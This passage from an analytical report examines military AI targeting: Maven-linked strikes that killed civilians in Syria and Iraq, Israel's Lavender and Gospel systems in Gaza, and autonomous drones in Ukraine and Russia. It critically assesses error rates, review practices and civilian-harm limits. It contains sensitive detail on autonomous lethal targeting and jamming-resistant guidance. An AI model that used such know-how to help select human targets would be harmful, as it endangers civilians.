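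Changes in reporting could also have raised the count. According to Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia*, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism originally gathered much of the data on strikes before 2019, so the record-keeper changed during the second period. Outside attention also grew: The Nation's *Death From Above* reports that US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, added a line about alleged civilian casualties to a press release hours before Amnesty International published a report on the subject. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that several countries' forces operate in Somalia, so a broad count of alleged US strikes may include some that others carried out.

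The choice of baseline matters even more. Garowe Online's *Under Trump, US military Ops in Somalia caused mass civilian deaths* reports an older Airwars tally of at least 134 civilian deaths in 276 strikes and ground operations during Trump's first term, against at least 59 in 67 under the two previous presidents. On this longer comparison, civilian deaths per operation fell from 0.88 to 0.49 under Trump. The reasons for not attributing the later rise to Maven also apply to this fall.

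The mix of targets may also have shifted. The Combating Terrorism Center, a research centre at West Point, distinguishes strikes on senior leaders from "collective self-defense" strikes, which disrupt threats to US or partner forces. A crew defending troops under fire has less time to look for civilians than one that has followed a single leader for weeks. If the share of urgent strikes grew after 2017, deaths per strike could have risen regardless of what software the analysts used.

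The military and outside monitors disagree about who counts as a civilian, so official figures cannot settle how many civilians the strikes harmed. In 2018 Africa Command tracked 14 allegations of civilian casualties in Somalia and judged two credible, according to an internal document that The Intercept (2019) obtained. The document and a former special operations commander's remarks suggested that the command might be classing every military-aged man it killed as a combatant. The Intercept (2020) reported that by early 2020 the command had admitted to only two civilian casualties in more than a decade of operations, a woman and a child killed on 1 April 2018. Pulitzer Center's *Civilian Harm* (2023) identifies them as Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter Mariam, who had caught a ride with some men to visit family.

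### Data that would separate the explanations

Airwars could partly test Maven's effect on civilian harm with the data it already has. The two years before Maven include some months under the strict rules and some under the looser ones. If harm jumped when the rules changed and stayed level after December 2017, Maven would look largely irrelevant. The numbers would be small, but the comparison would be fairer than the published one.

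A proper test would need a record of each strike showing whether Maven was running, whether its detection first drew attention to the target, which rules applied, who approved the strike and what kind of target it was. It would also need a casualty count from someone other than the unit that fired. Researchers could then compare similar strikes under the same rules, with and without Maven. Its uneven spread offered a chance to do this, since the software reached more than 60 sites in 2018 while many potential users remained reluctant.

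Somalia alone has had too few strikes for a reliable comparison. A researcher would need nearly 600 strikes in each group to have a good chance of detecting a real difference between civilian harm in one strike in seven and one in five, and Airwars lists only 302 declared US actions in Somalia since 2007. The researcher would have to add strikes from Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan, where terrain and rules differed.

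Casualty counts also don't measure the harm that supporters expect Maven to prevent. If an analyst sees a child in a Maven detection and the commander calls off the strike, nobody outside the military learns of it. Records of cancelled strikes would be the best evidence in Maven's favour, and the Pentagon could release totals without revealing much about how the software works.

The US has been disclosing less about its strikes. Project Maven has been exempt from freedom-of-information requests since shortly after the Google protests of 2018. In 2019 Trump revoked a requirement for an annual public report on civilian casualties outside declared war zones, according to Common Dreams (2020). *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that Africa Command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025. At the pace in the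 title, outsiders have more strikes to assess than ever, with less official information about each.

### The van at Barisha

On the night of 26 October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. Most US surveillance was focused on the compound. According to Shabibi's account of Manson's book, Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

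One of the three men in the van, Barakat Ahmad Barakat, later said that the other two were friends driving him home from work at an olive press. NPR (2019), the US public broadcaster, named the friends as the cousins Khaled Mustafa Qurmo, 27, and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, 30. Both cousins died. Barakat's left hand was badly injured. He lost his right hand, and surgeons later amputated part of that arm.

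The military's own timeline is in a redacted report that NPR obtained by suing the Pentagon. At 11.26 p.m. the van approached a junction where US forces had just fought combatants, then turned towards the compound. It drove 165 metres along that road, and US forces did not try to stop it. At 11.27 an aircraft fired warning shots across the road about 15 metres ahead. NPR's *Pentagon files reveal flaws in U.S. claims about Syrian casualties* (2023) calculates that even at 15 miles an hour, the driver would have had two or three seconds to react. The aircraft then hit the van, and forces fired again at the men as they fled.

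Maven correctly labelled the van as a vehicle. If the men were civilians, the mistake was treating it as hostile, a judgement people made in about a minute. Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian casualties, called the incident a misidentification. Shabibi's phrase "AI-powered attack" therefore overstates the software's part. The software may well have mattered, though, because without it the van might have passed unnoticed and unharmed, or troops might have spotted it a few seconds later anyway. Barakat needed someone to spend longer finding out who was in the van, and more accurate detection would not have helped him.

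The account of Maven's role relies on Manson's book, and Kraus wonders whether Manson's sources sometimes gave her a curated view of the project. Insiders could easily have told this story as a success, with the algorithm detecting an approaching threat that tired analysts had missed.

After NPR's first report, a military spokesman said that a formal investigation was under way (NPR, 2020). In 2023 Central Command said it had never ordered one, because it had "deemed the civilian casualty allegations not credible". It had instead produced a 14-page credibility assessment, dated June 2020, in which reviewers concluded that the men had shown "hostile intent" by ignoring the warning shots. The reviewers did not contact Barakat. An analyst recommended a top-secret annex with any intelligence that the men were combatants, but Central Command later found no record that anyone had written it.

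Military officials also initially said that the van had fired on US helicopters, but according to a 2020 email, there was no shooting from it. A pilot had reported secondary explosions, which would suggest weapons on board, but the reviewers could not establish what had exploded.

The reviewers also faulted photographs of the wreck for lacking metadata, the embedded record of a photo's time and place. Most social media companies remove it automatically. Airwars found no demand for metadata in its review of 1,300 earlier assessments, according to Just Security's *Baghdadi Raid Documents Suggest New US Standards for Assessing Civilian Harm*. The Pentagon opened a second review after NPR's 2023 investigation and has never released the results. Maven's part became public only in 2026, so NPR's reporters and Barakat's advocates could not ask about it while they were pressing the military for answers.

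### The death of Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

In the second case, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria on the night of 2–3 February 2024, in response to a drone attack on a US base in Jordan. Later that month Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, volunteered to Bloomberg that Maven had helped to identify the targets. "We've been using computer vision to identify where there might be threats," she said. This was the military's first public statement of this kind about specific strikes, according to Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026).

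One strike in Iraq hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old construction student who was standing a few metres away. His brother Anmar identified his remains, which the family took two days to gather.

The US Air Force chief of staff signed a letter of condolence in January 2025, and that summer the Defense Department admitted to one civilian casualty in the strikes, whom Airwars identified as al-Rawi. The letter did not explain the strike or mention who might be held accountable for it. Anmar says the family received no compensation from the United States. Airwars attributes the night's targeting to the 18th Airborne Corps, but neither the letter nor Central Command's answers to Airwars identified who approved the attack on the car.

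A Central Command spokesperson told Airwars and The Independent that a "comprehensive internal investigation" had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", but also that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was among the 85 that Moore had described. It is documented that US forces killed al-Rawi and admitted it, and that an official credited Maven with helping to find that night's targets. It is reasonable to infer that Maven picked out this particular car, but that remains unproven, and Airwars was right to put a question mark in its title.

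Even if it did, the label may have been right. Al-Rawi was a bystander, and staff estimate the risk to bystanders separately. To find out which step failed, an investigator would need the target folder, the casualty estimate and the record of what the analysts saw.

The two answers may be less contradictory than they look. Airwars has reviewed hundreds of US civilian-harm assessments and says they have not examined the technology behind the choice of target. Investigators who don't check whether AI was used will find no indication of it. If Maven kept the kind of records its supporters describe, Central Command should have been able to look up the car in them.

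## Gospel and Lavender: Israel's target recommendation systems in Gaza

Israeli intelligence officers have described in detail how they reviewed the software's output in Gaza, but Human Rights Watch (2024), which examined the military's software tools one by one, could not document when or where the military used them. For the US strikes in Somalia and Iraq, outsiders know almost nothing about how anyone reviewed the software's output, though they know the names of some of the dead.

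Most of the detail comes from one investigation, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024), for the Israeli news sites +972 Magazine and Local Call. It draws on anonymous interviews with six intelligence officers who had served in the war that followed the Hamas-led attack of 7 October 2023 and had worked directly with AI that generates targets. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, a commentary from a London defence think tank, cautions that nobody can fully verify such reports unless the Israeli military opens its systems to inspection.

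### What each system does

Gospel, or Habsora in Hebrew, proposes buildings and other places as targets. According to RUSI, a targeting directorate of hundreds of soldiers and analysts pools drone footage, intercepted communications, open-source material and data on how people move. Gospel searches this material for likely targets. Human Rights Watch, drawing on press reports, lists these targets as tunnels and other military sites, the family homes of suspected militants, and "power targets", which are civilian structures that the military attacks to shock the population into putting pressure on Hamas. The objection to power targets is to the category itself, so more accurate software would not make attacking them lawful.

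In a statement last updated in October 2026, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2024) says that Gospel only suggests objects that deserve an analyst's attention. It says the analyst must then examine the basis for the suggestion independently, and an authorised intelligence officer must approve the target.

The officers told Abraham that Lavender gives almost every one of Gaza's 2.3 million residents a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be active in the military wing of Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad. Developers gave the software data on known militants, and it extracted the features they share and looks for them in everyone else. A 2021 book by Yossi Sariel, who headed Unit 8200, the signals intelligence unit, gives examples of such features for a similar machine: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months, or moving house often.

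Human Rights Watch believes Lavender uses "positive unlabeled learning". Developers label some people as militants and leave everyone else unlabelled, because nobody has checked them. The model has labelled examples only of militants, and it flags people who resemble them as suspicious. That resemblance can become misleading in a war. For example, after Israel ordered more than a million people to leave northern Gaza in October 2023, a change of address was very weak evidence that someone was a militant.

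The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024) reproduces a statement in which the military calls Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence and denies using any AI that tries to predict whether a person is a terrorist. That denial is hard to reconcile with a February 2023 lecture in which Unit 8200's head of AI described a machine-learning tool "for finding new terrorists" that the military had first used in Gaza in 2021. Human Rights Watch thinks the tool was either Lavender or built on the same technology. Perhaps Lavender is only the database and another program supplies the ratings, but the effect on the people rated would be much the same.

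Where's Daddy? tracks the phones of people whom officers have already marked and alerts an officer when one of them enters a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a tool with this function but could not confirm how it works. The military does not mention the tool in its two statements. A phone's location is an unreliable guide to its owner's location because people in Gaza lend, lose and swap phones. Estimating a position from nearby phone masts is also too imprecise to place someone in a given house.

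### From a rating to a strike

A man who repairs phones in Gaza City might have kept a handset that once belonged to a Hamas member. The officers named this as a source of false ratings, along with sharing a militant's name and nickname. If Lavender gave him a score of 78, whether he became a target would depend on the threshold people chose. "We rank the results and determine the threshold," the Unit 8200 lecturer said.

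The repairer is not on the list when the threshold is 80, but he joins it if officers lower the threshold to 75, even though the evidence against him is the same. An officer then briefly checks the entry and adds him to the tracking software, which sends an alert when his phone reaches home. Staff estimate how many civilians are in the building and choose a weapon, and a commander approves the strike.

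Lowering the threshold also tends to make the list less accurate, because the people it adds resemble known militants less closely. These numbers are invented for a single town:

| Lowest score marked | People on the list | Militants | Civilians | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 100 | 95 | 5 | 5% |
| 80 | 200 | 180 | 20 | 10% |
| 70 | 400 | 300 | 100 | 25% |

Lowering the cutoff score from 80 to 70 adds 200 people to the list, 80 of them civilians, so 40 per cent of the additions are wrong. Officers who tested the list at 80 and still quoted 90 per cent accuracy at 70 would badly overstate its accuracy.

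The army may have lowered its threshold when it ran short of targets. A senior officer whom Abraham calls B. said that on such days "we attacked at a lower threshold". The list reached 37,000 people at its peak, but B. said the number changed constantly with the definition of a Hamas operative. When the definition widened, the machine began to list police officers and civil defence workers. The figure of 37,000 is therefore not an estimate of how many militants Gaza had.

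The pressure for more targets came from above. *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026) cites a newspaper account of a cabinet meeting about 48 hours into the war, at which the chief of staff reported 1,500 targets struck and Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu asked, "Why not 5,000 targets?" B. recalled superiors shouting for more targets. Another officer added about 1,200 people to the tracking software on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped, and later thought this had been a serious decision for someone of his rank.

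The military denied to Abraham that a kill list of 37,000 people existed, and told The Guardian in a statement that Lavender is "not a list of confirmed military operatives eligible to attack". The second denial is compatible with much of what the officers said, because a list of people above a threshold contains suspects whom nobody has yet confirmed as operatives. The military and the officers disagree over whether anyone confirmed them before the bombing.

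### What reviewers did in twenty seconds

The officers said the military used Lavender only as an aid at first. About two weeks into the war, by their account, it approved the automatic adoption of Lavender's lists, and officers no longer had to look at the underlying intelligence or ask why the software had marked someone. B., who said "I had zero added value as a human," spent about 20 seconds on each person, usually listening to a voice to confirm that it was a man's. Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their military wings, so a woman's voice meant an error.

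This check could catch a wrongly marked woman but not a wrongly marked man. The phone repairer would pass it even if B. listened for twenty minutes, because his voice contains no evidence of whether he belongs to any group. B. lacked time, but lacked independent information even more.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It says that an analyst must always verify independently that a target is lawful, that inclusion in Lavender cannot be the sole basis for attacking someone, and that the officers who identify targets are not the ones who decide to strike them. Most of these statements describe what its directives require, and officers may routinely ignore directives. But the officers who gave this account said the army itself had given sweeping approval, and if they are right, the relaxed practice was official. The military's statement includes no review times or rejection rates that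 could settle the matter.

The 20 seconds also covered only one part of the process. B. said that permission to bomb still depended on an examination of the expected civilian harm, so the figure does not measure the total human attention each strike received.

One officer who defended the practice said that in war there is no time to investigate every junior militant. The arithmetic only partly supports his claim. Before this war, officers cross-checked evidence that a person was a senior commander, established where he lived and learned when he was at home. They did this for a few dozen people and could never have done it for 37,000. But they probably could have given each file a short review, even if it lasted longer than 20 seconds. At 20 seconds each, 37,000 reviews take about 206 hours. At ten minutes each, still far less than the old procedure took, they would take about 6,200 hours,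 or 31 hours per person for a staff of 200. The targeting directorate had hundreds of people, though they had other work too.

### What the 10 per cent error rate measures

The army approved relying on Lavender after intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people the software had selected and found it right about 90 per cent of the time. If the same error rate applied to all 37,000 people Lavender marked, about 3,700 of them were wrongly identified.

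The 3,700 figure counts men wrongly marked, not people wrongly killed. Abraham does not report how many of the 37,000 marked men the air force attacked or killed. An officer identified as C. said there were always another 36,000 waiting. Some of the wrongly marked men presumably survived the strike or never triggered an alert. The figure also excludes the relatives and neighbours who died beside men whom Lavender had rated correctly.

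The rate is an estimate from a sample. If the sample contained 300 people, the margin of error would put the true rate between roughly 7 and 13 per cent, or 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000. That margin applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample, and B. said that officers later lowered it.

It is also unclear what the checkers counted as correct. Abraham writes in one place that the sample measured a person's "affiliation with Hamas" and elsewhere that 10 per cent were not members of its military wing. These are different tests, since Hamas also ran Gaza's government and employed its police. The military's legal standard is membership of an armed group or direct participation in hostilities. A source who had worked with the data scientists said that they trained Lavender on some Internal Security Ministry employees and loosely called civil defence workers Hamas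 operatives. If the checkers used the term as loosely, the share of people whom the military could not lawfully target was above 10 per cent.

The checkers also had no fully reliable record to compare Lavender's results against. Israel had not routinely tracked junior operatives before the war, so staff probably judged many cases from the same kind of surveillance data that the model used. If the staff and the model both attributed a phone to the wrong brother, the test would count the error as a correct identification. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes came from phones that militants had passed to a son, an older brother or some other man, and it is not known whether the sample caught any of these.

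The error rate is the share of people on the list who were wrongly marked, not the share of Gaza's population. If 3,700 of Gaza's 2.3 million residents were wrongly marked, that is about one in 620. A model can be right about nearly everyone and still produce a list on which one person in ten doesn't belong. The 2026 paper *From Democracies to Autocracies* calls the figure a "10% identification error margin", which makes it sound like a technical specification, but it comes from one internal check known through anonymous officers. The military says its tools reduce errors but has published no rate of its own.

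B. still had a serious argument for using the machine. Everyone in the unit had lost people on 7 October, and B. had "more trust in a statistical mechanism than a soldier who lost a friend". Angry analysts might well have made worse lists by hand, but nobody has published an error rate for the manual process, so the two methods can't yet be compared.

### How many civilians a strike could kill

One officer told Abraham that in the first weeks the military allowed a strike on a junior militant to kill up to 20 civilians, while another put the limit at 15. In earlier wars it had authorised no civilian deaths for targets of that rank. In this war it several times approved killing more than 100 civilians to hit a battalion or brigade commander. B. said the limit for junior militants fell to five after the first week, which made attacks very difficult because "if the whole family was home, we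 couldn't bomb it". Superiors then raised the limit again.

The military says that it weighs expected harm against military advantage for each strike individually, never by category, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive. It also denies having had a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes. The first claim contradicts the officers' account, because a limit of 15 civilian deaths per junior militant, whatever his role, is a categorical rule however it is documented.

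The Jerusalem Post's *Israel’s AI in Gaza, unpacking the claims of NAZA documentary* fairly argues in the military's favour that calculating civilian harm does not show an intention to cause it. Matías Rott, a cyber intelligence expert, told its reporter that software that makes these calculations can help planners choose a weapon or an angle of attack that spares the building next door. The article concludes that the more important dispute is over the limits and the reliability of the estimates.

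The estimates look unreliable. Abraham reports that automated software miscounted the civilians in each household. In May 2024 Human Rights Watch found data, apparently published by mistake, in the source code of the military's evacuation website. The data divided Gaza into 620 blocks and included population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but it resembled press descriptions of a system that tracked more than a million phones to show which areas had emptied. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, so such a system could wrongly count a family whose phones had died as having left.

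Three officers said that, to save expensive bombs, the military used only unguided ones on junior targets, and that these usually destroyed the whole house. The military replied that unguided bombs are standard in developed armed forces, that its aircraft calculate the release point precisely, and that a clear majority of its munitions were guided. CNN reported in December 2023 that US intelligence estimated the unguided share at about 45 per cent. Both claims about the share can be true, but neither shows which bombs the military used on the homes of low-ranking men.

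### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Much of the later research relies on the same interviews. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026), a paper on military AI, acknowledges that information on Lavender comes mainly from reporters who spoke to Israeli analysts. *Genocide by Algorithm in Gaza* (2026) quotes a UN Special Rapporteur who in June 2025 named all three systems as tools for generating target lists, but the passage gives no new information on review times or errors. In the September 2026 interview *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system*, the researchers Taylor Kate Woodcock and Rainer Rehak discussed an analysis that found Lavender in breach of international humanitarian law.

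The main new testimony comes from a documentary that premiered in Venice the same month. Abraham and Szor (2026) say in *‘NAZA’* that they interviewed 24 Israeli soldiers, most of them intelligence officers, over three years. The title is the military's Hebrew acronym for collateral damage. The larger number of interviewees is less of an independent check than it seems, because Abraham also wrote the 2024 investigation and the film-makers had already published some of the testimony in earlier articles.

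One officer in the film described hundreds of cases in which he knew that a family was at home, with a television on or a baby crying, and cleared the bombing anyway. Asked why, he said, "You understand that the objective is to destroy." Automation bias does not explain this, because he had independent information and it was correct. Abraham and Szor infer that the killing of civilians was intentional, which the military denies. Even without accepting their inference, more information helps a reviewer only if the reviewer is looking for reasons to stop. The film-makers add that in many cases the target turned out not to be in the house, as Abraham had also reported in 2024.

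There is little public evidence about Israel's use of language models. According to All Israel News, the military uses systems modelled on technologies like GPT to sort and analyse Arabic-language social media, and an innovation centre in Unit 8200 called The Studio develops AI with reservists from Google, Microsoft and Meta. Sorting messages comes early in target development, and a model that misread a joke or slang could add a false detail to someone's file. The All Israel News report does not describe a language model that rates people or nominates targets.

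The military has extended its shared data systems to the 2026 campaigns in Iran and Lebanon. The commander of its Matzpen software unit says in Ynetnews' *Seconds that save lives* that "everyone is holding the same system with the same data." Like Maven's single map, a shared system spreads both corrections and errors quickly.

### Errors by the model and choices by commanders

A hypothetical case helps separate the harm caused by a model's mistakes from the harm caused by policy. Suppose the air force bombs the homes of 1,000 men whom Lavender has marked as junior militants, and Lavender is wrong about one man in ten. Suppose also that each strike kills the marked man and ten civilians, a number taken from one officer's example of a militant at home. The strikes would kill 10,000 relatives and neighbours and 100 men who were not militants, a total of 10,100 civilians.

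A perfect model would remove the 100 mistaken strikes and save 1,100 of these people. The other 9,000 would still die, because the limit of 15 would still permit the remaining strikes. If commanders set the limit at five and the estimates were accurate, none of the strikes could go ahead while everyone was at home, even with the flawed model. Real households varied and many people survived, so these numbers are not estimates for Gaza. They show that most of the harm the officers described lies outside the 10 per cent of strikes that were mistaken.

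The software still matters to the total because it affects how many strikes are possible. Sariel complained in his book of a "human bottleneck" in finding and approving targets, which had also kept the list of people whom the military would bomb in their homes to a few dozen. Ben Daniel argues that killing on this scale would have been impossible without AI, but that is less certain, because the government might have bombed as heavily with worse lists or none. The military had struck 1,500 targets in the first two days, well before it approved the automatic use of Lavender's lists. In the newspaper account, when approved targets ran short, Netanyahu said "I don't care about targets" and told the army to bring down buildings.

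Commanders could have changed the threshold, the length of the review or the limit on civilian deaths without retraining the model. According to B., the threshold and the limit both changed repeatedly during the war, and the threshold went down partly because of the demand for more targets.

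## Ukraine: where decision support meets autonomous weapons

In Gaza, by the officers' accounts, software recommended a target and people then sent a separate weapon to strike it, whereas in Ukraine some of the software runs on the weapon itself. The Russian and Ukrainian armies both use programs that, like Maven, collect reports on a shared map and help crews choose what to hit. They also fit drones with small computers that can finish an attack after the pilot loses contact. A few of the newest drones reportedly choose their own targets, which makes them autonomous weapons.

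### Software on the ground

Ukraine's best-known system is Delta, a shared digital map that combines troops' reports, drone video and sensor data. Kropyva, a tablet app, helps artillery crews plot targets and calculate their fire, and GIS Arta matches a reported target to a gun within range. If a drone pilot marks a howitzer on such a map, a commander can assign it to a battery ten kilometres away without a series of radio calls. Most of this relies on networks and arithmetic rather than AI. Machine learning is used to search the video, as in the Defence Ministry's Avengers platform, which labels vehicles.

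Kramer (2026) reports in *Enter the killer robots* that the ministry holds more than 5 million annotated battlefield videos. Mykhailo Fedorov, then the defence minister, said in May 2026 that Ukraine was working with Palantir on systems to analyse air attacks, process intelligence and plan strikes deep inside Russia. He did not explain how staff would check the systems' results. Russian forces have a comparable tool, Strelets, a portable device that passes target coordinates to artillery, but far more is known about the AI on Russian drones.

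### Software on the drone

Most small attack drones are first-person-view (FPV) drones, which a pilot flies by watching video from the drone's camera. Jammers overpower the radio signal, often just as the drone nears its target. With terminal guidance, also called last-mile targeting, the pilot selects an object on the screen while the video still works. The software then tracks the object by its appearance and steers the drone towards it, even if the signal fails.

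The simplest versions follow a patch of pixels and can lose a vehicle when it drives into shadow. Newer ones recognise the object. One Ukrainian module recognises targets at 150 to 800 metres, depending on their type, and can guide a drone from up to a kilometre away, according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian drones get smarter with AI system* (2024). A module from the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law costs about $70, The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reports. Resilience Media's *Face to Face with Mykhailo Fedorov* names two other developers, NORDA Dynamics and Vyriy Drone, and cites an official count of more than 100 companies working on drones with machine vision.

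CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* puts the share of drones that engage their target at 10 to 20 per cent without autonomous navigation and 70 to 80 per cent with it. At 15 per cent, a unit needs about six or seven drones per success, and at 75 per cent it needs fewer than two. A source quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Forbes*, a summary of a Forbes article, objected that a skilled pilot with good equipment can also reach 80 per cent. They may both be right, because the software helps most when the pilot is inexperienced or the jamming is heavy. The figures count drones that reached their target, so they don't measure how often the target was the right one.

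Russia's equivalents are harder to judge, since much of the evidence comes from its enemy or its own publicity. The Institute for the Study of War's *The battlefield AI revolution is not here yet* found footage of the Lancet-3 drone striking artillery but no footage of it attacking camouflaged targets, and noted that Western experts doubted how automated it was. UNITED24 Media's *Ukraine reportedly shoots down Russia's new AI-powered Shahed-136 drone* describes an Nvidia computer that guides the drone in its final approach, as one does in the V2U, another Russian drone. Navigating by camera is a different and much older ability. US Tomahawk missiles were matching camera images of the ground to stored ones in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a study of Russian long-range weapons.

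### One attack, three arrangements

Suppose a reconnaissance drone films a Russian army truck parked beside a farmhouse, 12 kilometres from a Ukrainian drone team. An attack drone flying at 72 kilometres an hour (20 metres a second) arrives in ten minutes. A jammer near the truck cuts the radio link over the last 400 metres. The distances and times are invented, but they fit the module described above.

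| Time since launch | Pilot steers to impact | Pilot picks, drone finishes | Drone searches and picks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 min | Pilot has seen the truck and watches live video | Pilot has seen the truck and watches live video | Operator sets a search area and the category "truck", and has no link after launch |
| 9 min 30 s (600 m away) | Pilot aims at the truck | Pilot selects the truck on screen | Software compares what it sees with its categories |
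| 9 min 40 s (400 m away) | Video fails and the drone will probably miss | Video fails and the drone flies on | Software chooses a truck |
| 10 min | Probable miss | Probable hit | Probable hit on whatever it chose |
| Last chance to stop | 9 min 40 s, or just before impact without jamming | 9 min 40 s | Launch |

If a farmer cycles up to the truck five seconds after the pilot selects it, the pilot still has video for another five seconds and can turn the drone away. If the farmer arrives ten seconds later, jamming has cut the video and nobody sees him. A drone that a pilot must steer will then probably crash nearby, while one with terminal guidance will hit the truck. Jamming therefore sometimes protects bystanders by accident, and terminal guidance removes that protection by preventing the misses.

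The blind period in this example lasts 20 seconds, and the pilot chose the truck from recent video, so the pilot's judgement may well still hold. But the software could switch from the truck to a similar vehicle passing in front of it, and nobody would be able to correct the error.

When the drone selects its own target, the operator's information is at least ten minutes old, and older if the drone circles before it attacks. The truck may have left and a baker's van may have taken its place. The operator chose the area, the category of target and the time based on what was likely to be there, but never sees the object that the drone hits. A radio link would let someone supervise and veto the drone's choice, but the enemy could jam it.

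Distance makes these arrangements harder to tell apart. The Kyiv Independent describes a test in which a reconnaissance drone photographed a practice target and passed the images to a cheap attack drone, which used them to find it. The method could extend terminal guidance to 100 kilometres or more. A 100-kilometre flight would take about 83 minutes at the speed in the example. A person would still have chosen the individual target, but from much older pictures than those available to the operator who only set a search area 12 kilometres away.

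### What developers say and what they have tested

In March 2026, Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, said in an interview published by Air Force Times that automatic targeting captures "less than half of the targets" because the rest are camouflaged. He gave no figure for how often it marks the wrong thing. He thinks it suits large offensives against targets in the open. He said his company leaves the final decision to strike to an operator "to prevent civilians from getting under the blow". Every other Ukrainian drone firm that the reporter interviewed also said it leaves that decision to an operator.

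Ukrainian pilots also praise AI for finding things they would have missed. One soldier says in Мартищенко's *«Знайшов*, a Radio Svoboda report, that it can spot and mark a target a kilometre away that the pilot cannot see. This is compatible with Matviyuk's estimate, because a tool that misses most hidden vehicles can still find some that a tired pilot overlooks. The Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026) reports that Russian crews have begun painting vehicles with vivid stripes so that they no longer resemble the images the models learned from. Developers can retrain the models, but until they do, a pilot will recognise a striped lorry more easily than the software will.

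Matviyuk's statement about final decisions described what companies did with their products, but it no longer fully describes what either army has tried. The earliest reported exception dates from about mid-2024. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the chief executive of Aero Center, disclosed in June 2026 that ten quadcopters had flown to the front near Chasiv Yar and switched to a "Terminator mode", in which they attacked any target they found. His current company took no part. There was apparently no video of the attacks. Piloted drones sent afterwards found "a couple" of bodies, according to *Ukraine's one-time test used fully autonomous drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) treats Kokhanovskyy's disclosure as confirmation that the drones killed two Russian soldiers, but something else could have killed them on such a heavily contested part of the front.

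The Ukrainian government has not confirmed the test. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) says that Ukraine officially fields no system that selects and engages targets without a person, and prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. Taken literally, this prohibition would rule out terminal guidance, which Ukraine has installed in thousands of drones. The rule presumably bars AI from choosing the target but lets it steer the drone.

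Fedorov's account is stronger evidence, because he had been the minister responsible. *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says* (Kramer, 2026) reports an interview with him after his dismissal in July 2026. He said that Ukraine had used a drone that chooses its own targets, with no radio link, in strikes on occupied Crimea, though it was not in mass production. The Kyiv Independent had earlier seen no chance that Ukraine would soon let long-range drones select targets, because they fly over civilians. The tests in Crimea have made that judgement out of date. In LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток уже неможливо* (2026), soldiers of Ukraine's Khartia brigade also describe Bumblebee, a drone that can work with or without a pilot, made by former Google chief Eric Schmidt's company Swift Beat. "Without a pilot" could mean anything from finishing an attack alone to choosing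 the target.

### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a Russian Molniya drone killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men in the city of Zaporizhzhia. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports the findings of Ukrainian officers and investigators who examined the wreckage. Russian operators had programmed the drone to fly to a particular petrol station and then pick an exact target itself, most likely propane tanks. It hit a wall and exploded.

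The investigators found no antenna on the drones, but they did find a camera and an unencrypted Nvidia minicomputer. They said the computer held terrain images for navigation and code showing which objects the drone had learned to attack. The missing antenna proves little alone, since a drone that flies to fixed coordinates doesn't need one either. The code is the important evidence, and it comes from one side in the war. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that the computers in two other recovered drones were its own. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) points out that the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people does not appear in the newspaper's report.

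If the Ukrainian account is right, this was an autonomous attack within a small area that people had chosen. Local officials say Russia has been aiming these drones at petrol station pumps and tanks, and at military recruitment centres. A person sent this one to a petrol station in a city, and better image recognition would not have corrected that choice. The software or the drone's steering then failed, and nobody could stop it.

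It is unclear how common such drones are. Ukraine says Russia has been testing them in Zaporizhzhia since May, but three days before the fatal strike, the electronic-warfare specialist known as Flash was already reporting their mass use (Костенко, 2026, *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*). No independent count shows whether Russia's use is closer to small-scale testing or mass use.

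### Jamming, pilots and speed

The Institute for the Study of War (2025) explains that Ukraine developed machine vision partly because jamming was stopping drones before they reached their targets. Both sides also counter jamming without autonomy, by flying drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, which jammers cannot block and which lets the pilot watch until impact. The cable limits the drone's range and can snag, but it preserves human control under jamming, which supposedly makes that control impossible.

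Ukraine is short of people. Russia has about three times its manpower, according to a common estimate cited by the Kyiv Independent. Russia has also formed a unit, Rubicon, to hunt drone operators, according to RBC-Ukraine's *AI will remove drone operators from battlefield*. Flying drones remotely from Kyiv would protect pilots but would not ease the shortage, because each drone would still need a pilot.

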